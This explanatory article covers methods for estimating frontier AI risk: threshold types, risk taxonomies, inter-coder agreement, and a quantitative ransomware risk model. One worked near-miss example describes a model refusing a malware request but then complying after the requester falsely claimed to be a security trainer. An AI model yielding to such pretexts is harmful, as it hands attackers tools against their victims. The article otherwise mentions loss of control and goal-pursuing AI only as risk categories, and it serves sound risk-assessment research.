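# Estimating frontier AI risk: taxonomies, risk models and near-miss data

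## What a risk estimate is for and what it is built from

Estimating frontier AI risk means trying to put a figure, or at least a range, on how likely an advanced AI system is to contribute to serious harm and how severe that harm would be. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, so the systems it covers change as models improve. Most of the work concerns public safety and security: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems.

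A large part of this risk may depend on a small number of decisions. A developer decides whether to start a large training run and, later, whether to release the model. A regulator with the power to intervene decides whether to allow these steps. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that a company making such a "go/no-go" decision necessarily accepts some level of risk. In their example, a company that releases a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor uses the system's instructions to acquire a biological weapon. At the time, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the harm they would accept. Sixteen had just promised at the AI summit in Seoul to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but the promise did not specify what the thresholds should measure.

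### The terms, in one example

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. General business standards use the word more loosely, for any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including gains. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues prioritise the narrower safety definition in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). They also give a simple example that can illustrate the other terms. A criminal group with moderate resources attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An AI system harvests the email addresses, generates the malware and writes convincing phishing messages. Each step now takes less skill and time, so the group can attack and succeed more often.

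A risk factor is anything that makes the harm more likely or more severe, such as the model's coding ability, a missing filter on requests for malware, the number of criminal groups, or firms that keep no backups. A scenario is one sequence of events leading from risk factors to a harm. For example, the group gets access to the model, the model writes the message, an employee opens it, the malware spreads, and the firm loses its files. A risk model is a set of such scenarios with estimates of how often each starts, how likely each step is, and how much harm results.

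An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm. Some sources also count events in which a system broke a limit set by its operator. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, because of a safeguard, a person or chance. For example, the employee opens the message and the malware starts to run, but security software stops it before it locks anything. Small-scale harm is actual harm of the feared kind but far less severe, such as one dental practice losing two days of work when the feared harm is a campaign that halts thousands of firms at once. Koessler and colleagues rely on near misses and small-scale harm without defining either, so anyone who wants to count them has to define them first.

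An example with invented figures shows how the pieces combine. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year on small firms in one country, 2% succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is $4 million a year. If an AI system raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, successful attacks rise from 20 to 45 a year and the expected loss rises to $9 million. The marginal risk, meaning the risk the system adds to a stated baseline that excludes it, is $5 million a year.

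Koessler and colleagues want marginal risk stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark deaths. The baseline is harder to choose. It could be a world with no AI systems or one with the systems already on the market, and the second makes almost any new release look less harmful. If developers also include the systems they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

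### Three kinds of threshold

A threshold here is a value, set in advance, above which a developer has to take further safety measures. Compute, capability and risk thresholds differ in what they measure and how closely that quantity tracks harm.

Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations counts as posing systemic risk; the US executive order in force in mid-2024 used 10^26. These thresholds are attractive because developers can forecast the figure before training starts. But compute is only loosely linked to harm, because more compute tends to give more capability, and more capability tends to give more risk, but neither is certain. Two models trained with the same compute may differ a good deal in how well they write malware. Koessler and colleagues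 would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve scrutiny and some precautionary measures, and never to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which further safety measures are required. In the ransomware case, it might be the ability to break into a small firm's network without expert help. Testers can check for this with model evaluations, and the results are more closely related to harm than a count of operations is. But they don't account for how many criminals want to use the model, whether they can get access to it, or how well firms defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues complain that companies setting capability thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that is, which can make the thresholds too strict. Thresholds for different capabilities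 may also unintentionally correspond to quite different levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues still want capability thresholds to be the key trigger for safety measures, because evaluation results are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

Risk thresholds limit the likelihood and severity of harm, which is what people care about. For example, a threshold could set a maximum increase, in percentage points, in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. Because cyber and biological risks can be measured in the same unit, such as deaths or dollars, a company can also see where its safety spending is out of proportion. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for decisions in theory, but immature in practice. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base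 decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should play a more direct part.

Two years later the companies still worked mainly with capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues found that some would stop release or development when a model reaches a threshold, while others attach a set of safeguards to each level. Many leave no safety margin for errors in the tests.

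### The limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries do set numerical limits on risk. The best-known is in *AC 25.1309-1B*, current guidance on aircraft systems from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under this guidance, a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. Catastrophic means two or more people would die, usually with the loss of the airplane.

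The figure of one in a billion per hour applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA states that it is not a target for crashes. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours, divided across an assumed 100 failure conditions that can cause a fatal accident in a typical large aircraft.

Manufacturers calculate such a number from the failure rates of components, because observing aircraft in service would take too long. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to log a billion hours. In one example from the FAA, a hidden fault arises 4 times per million hours and can persist for 1,000 hours, which gives a probability of 0.004. A second failure arises once per 10 million hours, so its probability over a flight of two and a half hours is 0.00000025.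 A catastrophe requires both, so its probability on that flight is the product of the two, or one in a billion. The design still does not comply, because a separate rule caps the probability of the hidden fault at one in 1,000. The FAA also forbids any design in which a single failure is catastrophic, and it does not accept the calculated figure alone if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur.

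In the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) puts the boundary of unacceptable risk for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. It regards a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator may carry on if it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Koessler and colleagues quote both figures "per plant-year", but the draft uses them for the risk to an individual. The figures have no legal force of their own; inspectors use them to judge where to direct their attention. For a complex plant, ONR expects a probabilistic safety analysis, which combines the failure probabilities of safety measures into frequencies for whole accidents. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety report for a UK reactor design, compares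 the results of such an analysis with the regulator's numerical targets.

Neither limit transfers to AI as it stands, because one is set per flight-hour and the other per year of a person's life. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle, but they note that a group may need several years to develop a biological weapon, so the harm would fall outside the period.

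### Why AI developers mostly cannot do the same

Aircraft manufacturers and nuclear operators can calculate risk from past records. The FAA expects an applicant to justify its data sources and component failure rates, and ONR describes its framework as based on actual industrial information. For frontier AI, Koessler and colleagues found little data from past incidents, so an estimator has to rely on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. The harms of most concern may also be rare and very large, or unforeseen, and both kinds are hard to estimate in any industry.

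Poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail makes this worse. An aircraft engineer can name two faults that would together bring down an airplane and investigate whether they are independent. Nobody has a list of a language model's parts that would allow the same analysis. In 2024, risk models were underdeveloped, and so were risk taxonomies, the ordered categories into which analysts sort risk factors, events or harms.

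The information that does exist is split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them. Governments have the intelligence on how many malicious actors there are, what they can do and what they want, and on where society is vulnerable. In the ransomware case, the developer can count requests for malware and the police may know how many gangs are active, but neither can fill in the whole scenario alone.

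Aviation's numbers also leave out intentional harm, which is a central problem for AI. The FAA excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the external events it asks manufacturers to consider. Unlike a component, a ransomware gang tries again with a different approach after a safeguard stops it, so last year's success rate may be a poor guide to next year's.

In the invented example from earlier, suppose the developer has set a limit of $4 million a year in added losses. At a success rate of 3%, the system adds $5 million and exceeds the limit, but at 2.5% it adds $3.5 million and stays within it. A difference of half a percentage point in one guessed number reverses the decision, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose the lower guess.

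In more recent work, Ziosi and colleagues point to a method that breaks scenarios into steps and estimates each one, which has already been applied to nine cybersecurity risk models. They still call frontier AI risk modelling nascent compared with other safety-critical sectors, and they caution that evaluations measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses.

Aviation regulators faced a similar difficulty with emergency exits and similar cabin equipment. The FAA concluded that too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability, so it exempted the equipment from the probability rules and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now follows much the same logic, since it ties safety measures to something people can test when they can't determine the probability of harm.

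### The 2024 proposal and the order of work

Koessler and colleagues do not treat the difficulty as permanent. In their conclusion they name the work that "may be among the most useful ways forward": "developing risk taxonomies and risk models", "gaining experience with risk estimation methods", and "gathering data about the occurrence of risk factors, near misses, and small-scale harm". They give no order. One follows from what each piece of work needs before it can start:

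1. Classify. Analysts sort the risk factors by stated rules, so that coding ability, missing filters, capable gangs and absent backups each have a place. The modeller receives a list to draw scenarios from, and can see which categories no scenario has used yet.
2. Model. The modeller links the factors into scenarios and marks every step that needs a number. At this stage most of the numbers are blanks, and the blanks determine which events are worth counting.
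3. Define the events. For each step, someone writes down what counts as a near miss or a small-scale harm. Is a request for malware that the provider's filter blocks a near miss, or does the malware have to reach a firm first? Those who collect reports need one answer, or their counts will not add up.
4. Collect. Companies, governments and victims report events under those definitions, as airlines and hospitals have long done with theirs. The estimator needs the counts and also the exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could have occurred. Forty near misses in 1,000 attempted attacks and forty in a million are very different findings.
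5. Estimate. The estimator turns counts and exposure into rates, and judges the escalation probability, the chance that a near miss of a given kind would have gone on to serious harm. Expert judgement and test results fill the steps for which no one has data. The decision-maker gets a level of risk with a range around it.
6. Decide. The developer or regulator compares that range with the threshold, and then allows the activity, refuses it or demands further safety measures.

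The threshold has to be set before the risk is estimated. Ziosi and colleagues put setting criteria in the planning stage, before any analysis, and Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that has already seen its estimate has a strong incentive to find it acceptable. If the decision is to add a safety measure, such as a better malware filter, the estimator changes the steps in the risk model that the measure affects and recalculates.

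## Building a taxonomy of risk factors

Anyone sorting risk factors into categories first has to choose what to sort by, and the ransomware case could go in a different place under each choice. Sorting by cause, meaning who brought the harm about and whether they meant to, puts it under deliberate human misuse. Sorting by hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, puts it under the model's ability to write malware. Sorting by system property splits that hazard into what the model can do, what it knows about computer networks and what it has access to. Sorting by pathway groups the case with others in which a few direct steps lead from one attacker to one victim. Sorting by harm puts it under financial loss, along with a crash set off by a faulty trading system, even though the two cases share almost no risk factors.

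A taxonomy can sort risks by cause, system property or harm, and the best choice depends on what the analyst wants to know. Sorting by cause helps with choosing safeguards, because identity checks on users may stop a gang but won't stop an accident. Sorting by system property helps a developer decide what to test before release. Sorting by harm lets a decision-maker compare different kinds of risk. Most published taxonomies therefore combine several of these approaches, and some do so without distinguishing between them.

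### The two MIT taxonomies

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database of published AI risks maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. For the current version, the team extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents, keeping the original wording. The team found that some existing frameworks dealt with how, when or why a risk arises, while others listed hazards and harms without exploring the causes. The two kinds did not fit into one scheme, so the team built two and coded the risks against both.

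The causal taxonomy has three fields:

- Entity: a human, an AI system, or other.
- Intent: the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, an unexpected one, or other.
- Timing: before deployment, after deployment, or other. Deployment means use by end users, not just by developers.

The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains grouped into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Ransomware would fall under malicious actors and misuse, in a subdomain that also covers weapons and mass harm.

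Slattery and colleagues developed these categories by adapting existing schemes. They coded a sample of risks with each scheme, changed whatever did not work and repeated the process. For the causal taxonomy they started from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 scheme, which crosses two timings with four causes (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently by the AI). The coders struggled with "cause" because it seemed to include intent and timing as well, so they replaced it with the actor responsible. They also merged separate codes for "both" and "unclear" into a single "other". For the domain taxonomy they started from six areas of language model risk that Laura Weidinger and colleagues set out in 2022. Failures of the AI system itself, attacks on AI systems, and competition between developers did not fit well in those areas, so they added a seventh domain and some new subdomains.

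In the repository, 42% of the coded risks are attributed to AI systems and 38% to humans. These are shares of the risks people have written about, so they don't show how often those risks lead to harm. The database also doesn't record likelihood or severity.

The causal fields also work much better for misuse than for loss of control. In the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons, coders attributed 76% of risks to humans, and classed 85% as intentional and 89% as occurring after deployment. In the subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals, they coded the timing of 48% as "other". Deployment is a poor dividing line for these risks because a model may misbehave in training, in a safety test or while the developer's own staff are using it. Someone estimating the risk of loss of control would do better with four stages: training, testing, internal use and public release.

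### System aspects and risk dimensions

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the system instead of the literature. Their taxonomy has four top categories:

- Capabilities: what the system can do, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge: what it knows that could enable harm, such as software vulnerabilities.
- Affordances: the inputs, configurations and surroundings that let it act, such as access to a particular interface.
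- Impact domains: where the effects land, whether on individuals, society or the biosphere.

The levels below these are groups of aspects, single aspects, clusters of hazards and finally individual hazards. An assessor fills in the bottom two levels for the system being assessed, with help from specialist lists. For example, ATT&CK, a catalogue of cyberattack techniques, has an entry for phishing. The assessor can adapt this entry into a hazard in which an AI system writes phishing messages tailored to each victim, and place the hazard under knowledge of psychology.

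Three procedures help the assessor find hazards not yet on any list. The first is to imagine a single aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. The second is to look separately for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody should want, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something people want. The last is to check how aspects might combine.

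Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let categories overlap, because real risks cross boundaries and a strict partition could hide interactions. This is sensible for finding hazards but makes them harder to count, because a single phishing case could appear under coding ability, psychology and access to email.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, drops the single category altogether and describes each risk along seven dimensions:

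- Intent: intentional or unintentional.
- Competency: harm from what the model does well, or from its failures.
- Entity: humans, AI, or a combination.
- Polarity: one agent or several.
- Linearity: a direct chain of events, or one with feedback loops and cascades.
- Reach: confined to those involved in the activity, or spilling over to others.
- Order: a first effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect.

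Classifying risks by dimension lets analysts reuse safeguards across risks that share a trait. For example, customer checks suit any intentional risk, and analysis of past failures suits unintentional ones. But the seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, so an analyst with a few hundred events would have none for most combinations.

The values can also be hard to assign. Chin rates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, first-order and internalised. "Internalised" means that the consequences mostly stay with those directly involved, but most victims of a released pathogen would have had no part in the attack, so a second coder using Chin's definition could reasonably choose "spillover".

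### The short lists of companies and regulators

Companies and regulators mostly work with much shorter lists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the safety frameworks of the Forum's members, which then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found an emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last includes systems that act against human intentions and systems that rapidly improve themselves. Every member's framework covered at least two of the three domains.

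The Forum considers such frameworks especially valuable when a model adds risk beyond existing tools such as search engines, there is a credible path to harm, and that harm could be severe, large in scale, and sudden or irreversible. Developers can use the same criteria to decide whether to add a new domain.

According to Chin, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a similar list of four systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Like the Forum, it selects risks by characteristics such as high velocity and harm that is difficult to reverse, but it also considers compounding or cascading effects and asymmetric impact. The main difference is harmful manipulation, so a developer that follows only the Forum's three domains would have no obvious category for a model used to sway voters.

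These lists help a developer decide which harms deserve the most attention, but they are a poor guide to which events to record. The Forum gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale damage, while the ransomware system in the invented example adds $5 million a year. If a company logs only events that qualify for its framework, it will have no record of the small-scale harms and near misses it could learn from.

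### Why harms and risk factors need separate lists

MIT's domain taxonomy contains both harms and risk factors. "Environmental harm" is a harm, while "competitive dynamics", "governance failure" and "lack of transparency" are conditions that make many different harms more likely. A single scenario, such as a gang using a capable model for ransomware, could go under either "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" or cyberattacks.

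An estimator needs a list of harms and a list of risk factors, with links between them. In the invented example, 45 successful ransomware attacks a year cost $200,000 each. A log of harms shows the total loss of $9 million, but not how much a better malware filter would reduce it. A log of risk factors might show that the filter misses 10% of malware requests, but not whether a missed request has ever hurt anyone. If investigators found that 30 of the 45 attacks used malware that got past the filter, halving the filter's misses might prevent up to 15 attacks and save $3 million a year, provided the gangs didn't switch to another tool.

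A single risk factor, such as a missing filter, can contribute to both ransomware and fraud, and one ransomware attack can depend on a dozen factors. The practical format is therefore a record for each event, with one field for the harm and another where the analyst can enter several factors.

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the center's AGORA collection of AI governance documents, which has separate headings for risk factors and harms. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a tool that displays risks, incidents and governance documents side by side for each subdomain. Readers can use it to see what exists on a topic, but listing a factor and an incident under the same heading does not establish that the factor contributed to the incident.

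### What developers, researchers and incident records miss

Any taxonomy reflects the sources its builders drew on. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared three such sources using MIT's seven domains: model cards, in which developers describe their models on the sharing platform Hugging Face; the MIT repository, which then held 967 risks; and the AI Incident Database, where volunteer editors collect media reports of harm, and which had 869 incidents in January 2025.

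Of 461,181 model cards in July 2024, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained just the unfilled template. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the sections that had been filled in. They had it assign each mention and each incident to a domain three times, and kept a domain only if it came up at least twice. For the MIT repository, they used the domains MIT had already assigned.

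| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system safety and failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

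Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical faults and hardly mentioned misuse, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Researchers covered misuse better but gave misinformation less attention than its share of incidents would suggest. The incident records also had a gap in their coverage of slow, diffuse harms such as rising inequality, which rarely produce a single newsworthy event. A more important gap for frontier AI is that fewer than 1% of the incidents involved AI systems pursuing their own goals, so they could not have been used to estimate a rate of loss of control.

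Some of these differences may come from coding errors. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the MIT repository, it matched the human codes 83% of the time. It put 32 risks, about 3% of the entries, under malicious use when people had placed them elsewhere. People coded the repository and the language model coded the incidents, so an error of that size could explain much of the five-point gap between researchers and incidents on misuse. It could not explain the 18-point gap for developers, because the same language model coded both their model cards and the incidents.

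The shares also include copied mentions of a risk. A developer who adapts a popular model often reuses its risk section, so one paragraph can be counted many times. The incident database depends on what journalists choose to cover. These problems make the comparison weak evidence of how common any harm is, though it is still good evidence that each source leaves out whole categories.

### Five tests of a usable taxonomy

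**Coverage** is the extent to which coders can place the events and factors they encounter. Slattery and colleagues could assign 87% of their extracted risks to a domain; the rest lacked detail or did not fit their definition of a risk. The frameworks they reviewed covered on average only 8 of the 24 subdomains in the MIT taxonomy, so a company that adopts one published framework is likely to miss many risks. Only 7% of the frameworks included risks from several AI systems interacting. It also helps to test a taxonomy on factors outside the AI system. For example, a firm's lack of backups does not clearly fit any of MIT's subdomains, even though it may determine how much a ransomware attack costs.

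The values in each field should not overlap, because the counts only add up if each event has exactly one value per field. MIT's causal fields meet this requirement because mixed cases go under "other". Its domains do overlap, so coders pick the most relevant one for each event. This prevents double counting, but the totals then depend on the coders' judgement. For example, AI-generated propaganda could be counted as either misinformation or misuse.

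**Agreement between coders.** Two people who code the same events independently should usually reach the same answer. The simple percentage of matches can mislead, because coders who use one category most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of events on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

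Suppose two coders sort 100 events into misuse and malfunction, and each calls 88 misuse and 12 malfunction. They agree on 80 misuses and 4 malfunctions, so p_o is 0.84. Chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79, so kappa is 0.24. The coders agreed on 4 of the 20 events that either of them called a malfunction. If each had split the events evenly and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa 0.68. This matters for frontier AI because the category of most concern is often rare.

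The published evidence on agreement between labellers is thin. Rao and colleagues report 84% agreement between GPT-4o and human labels on 50 risks. If that figure applies to the seven MIT domains, and both GPT-4o and the humans used the domains in the proportions found among model cards, kappa would be a respectable 0.76 or so. But with only 50 risks, the true agreement could plausibly be between about 71% and 92%. For the MIT repository itself, a single reviewer coded each risk and discussed doubtful ones with the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally tested whether outsiders can apply the categories reliably.

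The share of risks in each category can change between versions of a taxonomy even when the risks themselves have not changed. In the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, coders attributed 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to humans, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The figures are now 42% and 38%. Since then, the maintainers have expanded the repository from 43 documents to 74, and they had also planned to revise risk definitions as new frameworks came in, according to its *Repository Updates* (2024). Anyone tracking a trend should keep a fixed sample of old events, recode it under each new version and publish how many changed category.

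MIT's "other" code covers cases where the source was vague, where a human and an AI system were both responsible, and where neither was. These need separate codes because they call for different responses. If information is missing, someone can ask for it. If two values apply, the coder can record both in a separate note. Only an event that no category describes is a reason to change the taxonomy, and the maintainers should decide beforehand how many such events will trigger a review.

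### One near miss in two taxonomies

In the near miss from the ransomware example, security software stops the malware in time. Suppose the target is a dental practice and the criminal got his phishing email and malware from a publicly available AI model. The model refused his first request but complied the next day, when he claimed to be a security trainer.

| Part of the event | MIT's two taxonomies | System-aspect taxonomy |
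|---|---|---|
| The criminal wanted to extort money | Entity: human; intent: intentional | No top-level category |
| The model was already public | Timing: after deployment | Affordance: public access |
| It wrote working malware and a convincing email | No separate field | Capabilities: coding and persuasion; domain knowledge: cybersecurity and psychology |
| The false story got past the refusal | Possibly "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" | An incompetence-based hazard |
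| The practice could have lost its files | Cyberattacks, or fraud and scams | Impact domain: individuals and society |
| Security software stopped the malware | No field | No top-level category |

MIT's taxonomies produce one compact record that preserves the criminal's intent and is easy to add to others. But the coder has to choose between three plausible subdomains, and the record may omit why the model complied. The system-aspect taxonomy keeps the details a developer needs to fix the model, but it splits one event into half a dozen entries, and a reader can't tell from those entries alone whether the event was an attack or an accident.

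Neither design has a field for the step that made this a near miss, so the event would get the same codes if the practice had lost everything. An estimator would need to add at least two fields, one for how far the event got and one for what stopped it.

### How a taxonomy fails in use

A growing "other" category is the easiest warning sign to spot. The share of risks attributed to neither humans nor AI systems rose from about 15% in the first version of the MIT taxonomy to 20% in the current one. The increase could come from vaguer sources or from more risks in which people and AI systems act together, but both get the same code, so the total doesn't show which.

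A taxonomy's failures are harder to see when coders have no "other" category. Rao and colleagues also sorted the model card risks with the earlier six-category scheme, which has no place for technical faults in a model. Over 62% of the risks went into the representation and toxicity category. Many of these entries were about bugs and poor performance, but a reader would conclude from the figure that developers worry overwhelmingly about offensive and biased output. If one category suddenly holds most of the events, someone should read a sample of them before reporting the figure.

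Other categories cannot be counted. "Competitive dynamics", for example, has no clear start or end, so an analyst can't say how many cases there were last year, or out of how many opportunities. The analyst has to replace it with something observable that can be counted per release, such as a developer cutting short a planned safety test to meet a release date. This measure will miss some of what people mean by a race between companies, but two analysts with the same records could arrive at the same number.

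## Turning a taxonomy into a risk model

A taxonomy of risk factors shows what could contribute to a harm, but it doesn't give the order of events or their probabilities. To turn it into a scenario, an analyst has to decide what happens first, which factors must be present together, and which can substitute for one another. The analyst needs this sequence of steps before assigning probabilities.

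### Four kinds of diagram

Safety engineers have several standard ways to draw such a sequence:

- A fault tree starts from a bad outcome, such as a firm losing its files, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. It fits when the harm is well defined and the analyst is looking for ways to reach it.
- An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as an employee opening a malicious message, and branches forward depending on whether each safeguard works. It fits near misses well, because the branches end at different distances from harm.
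- A bow-tie diagram has one event in the middle, its causes and the safeguards against them on the left, and its consequences and the measures that limit them on the right. It fits best when a decision-maker needs to see where safeguards are missing.
- A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a probability for each variable given the ones that point to it. It fits when several steps share a cause, or when the analyst expects to revise the estimate as evidence comes in.

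To estimate the chance that a two-step attack succeeds, the analyst multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given that the first succeeded. If either of two routes is enough and the attacker can try both, the chance of success is one minus the chance that both fail. Routes that work 60% and 30% of the time give 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%, provided they fail independently. If the attacker has to commit to one route, the chance of success is that route's probability alone.

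### SaferAI's method in six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at the research organisation SaferAI that uses three types of parameter: how often a sequence of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows if it does. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm per year. For deliberate misuse, how often the sequence starts depends on the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. AI may affect these two numbers differently, increasing the number of attackers by tempting new people to attack and the number of attempts by letting existing attackers work faster.

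1. Choose the scenarios. The analyst lists types of attacker, target and attack, preferably from existing taxonomies, and combines them. In the cyber case this gives 560 combinations. The analyst drops the unrealistic ones and favours those that have happened often and those where AI is likely to help.
2. Break each scenario into parameters. The analyst keeps splitting a step until a specialist could estimate each part, but leaves out steps that the attacker could do without and steps whose failure is already counted elsewhere.
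3. Estimate the baseline, a world in which attackers make negligible use of AI. The figures come from historical rates, case studies and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues consider AI incident reports too scarce for this, so they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Estimate how AI changes each parameter. Specialists give a value for each of about five levels of ability, and the hardest benchmark task that a system can reliably solve marks its level.
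6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

Choosing how finely to split a scenario involves a compromise. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, and they show where a safeguard would help most. But someone who estimates "the group gets into the network" as a single step draws on everything they know about past break-ins, including routes that a detailed model would leave out.

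The baseline makes it possible to calculate marginal risk, but it has no direct equivalent for loss of control, because without AI there is nothing to lose control of. Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review of a baseline catches errors. They gave a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities to check, after altering three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer and planted errors, so it doesn't show that a reviewer would notice a mistake that most of the field shares.

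For the simulation, each specialist gives a low estimate, a best guess and a high estimate for every parameter, and the analyst fits a probability curve to each set of three. The computer picks one specialist at random, draws one value from each of that person's curves and calculates the expected annual harm. The analyst repeats this many times to get a range of results and see how often the expected harm exceeds a given amount. Each run uses only one specialist's values because a person who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others too.

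The range describes uncertainty about the average year, not variation from year to year. Suppose one year in twenty brings $30 billion in damage and the rest bring none. The expected damage is $1.5 billion a year, but the chance that next year's damage exceeds $1 billion is only 5%. A decision-maker who cares about the worst years needs to model them separately, as Murray and colleagues recommend.

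### One ransomware model, followed to its total

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from invoice redirection by amateurs to espionage by states. In the fifth, criminal groups of about ten people attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, locking a victim's files and also threatening to publish them.

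To count the groups, Murray and colleagues start from about 700 affiliates, criminals who attack with ransomware supplied by someone else. They assume that 200 of these are groups of the right kind, 40% of those groups attack firms of the right size, 40% of those both lock and steal files, and 29% of those get in by the route the model covers. That leaves about nine groups, which they round to 10.

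The estimate of 200 attempts per group a year is based on three calculations. The first, from the hours that ten people can work, gives 150. The second, from records of successful attacks, gives 350, and the third, from the number of payouts a group might need to stay motivated, gives 400. The estimate gives most weight to the first.

| Baseline parameter | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
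| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining wider access rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding valuable systems and files | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
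| Taking the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Locking the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Victim pays | 15% | 30% | 50% |

The low and high values are 5th and 95th percentiles, so the estimators give the true value a 5% chance of lying below the range and a 5% chance of lying above it. The table omits two preparatory steps because Murray and colleagues set them at 100%, since an attack that fails at either step never starts.

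Ten groups making 200 attempts each a year make 2,000 attempts in total. Multiplying the success rates of the nine stages from getting in to locking the files gives an overall rate of 6.4%, so about 128 attacks succeed, and about 38 victims pay. Multiplying the 128 successful attacks by the invented damage figure used earlier, $200,000 per attack, would give a baseline of about $26 million a year.

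Murray and colleagues warn against combining most likely values in this way. The range for the number of groups extends much further above the most likely value of 10 than below it, so the average is higher than 10. A common approximation of the average gives the most likely value four times the weight of each of the low and high values. This produces averages of 13.5 groups, 229 attempts per group and a 5.7% success rate, or about 177 successful attacks a year instead of 128. At the same cost per attack, the expected loss rises from $26 million to $35 million, although the underlying estimates are the same.

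The ranges also show why simulation is more useful than a best case and a worst case. With every parameter up to locking the files at its low value, there would be one successful attack in 12 years, and with every one at its high value, there would be more than 8,500 a year. Both combinations are very unlikely, so the simulation gives them little weight.

An AI system can change the total through many parameters at once. If it raised each of the nine stage probabilities by a twentieth, for example from 60% to 63%, the success rate would go from 6.4% to 9.9%. Losses would rise by 55% before counting any extra groups or attempts.

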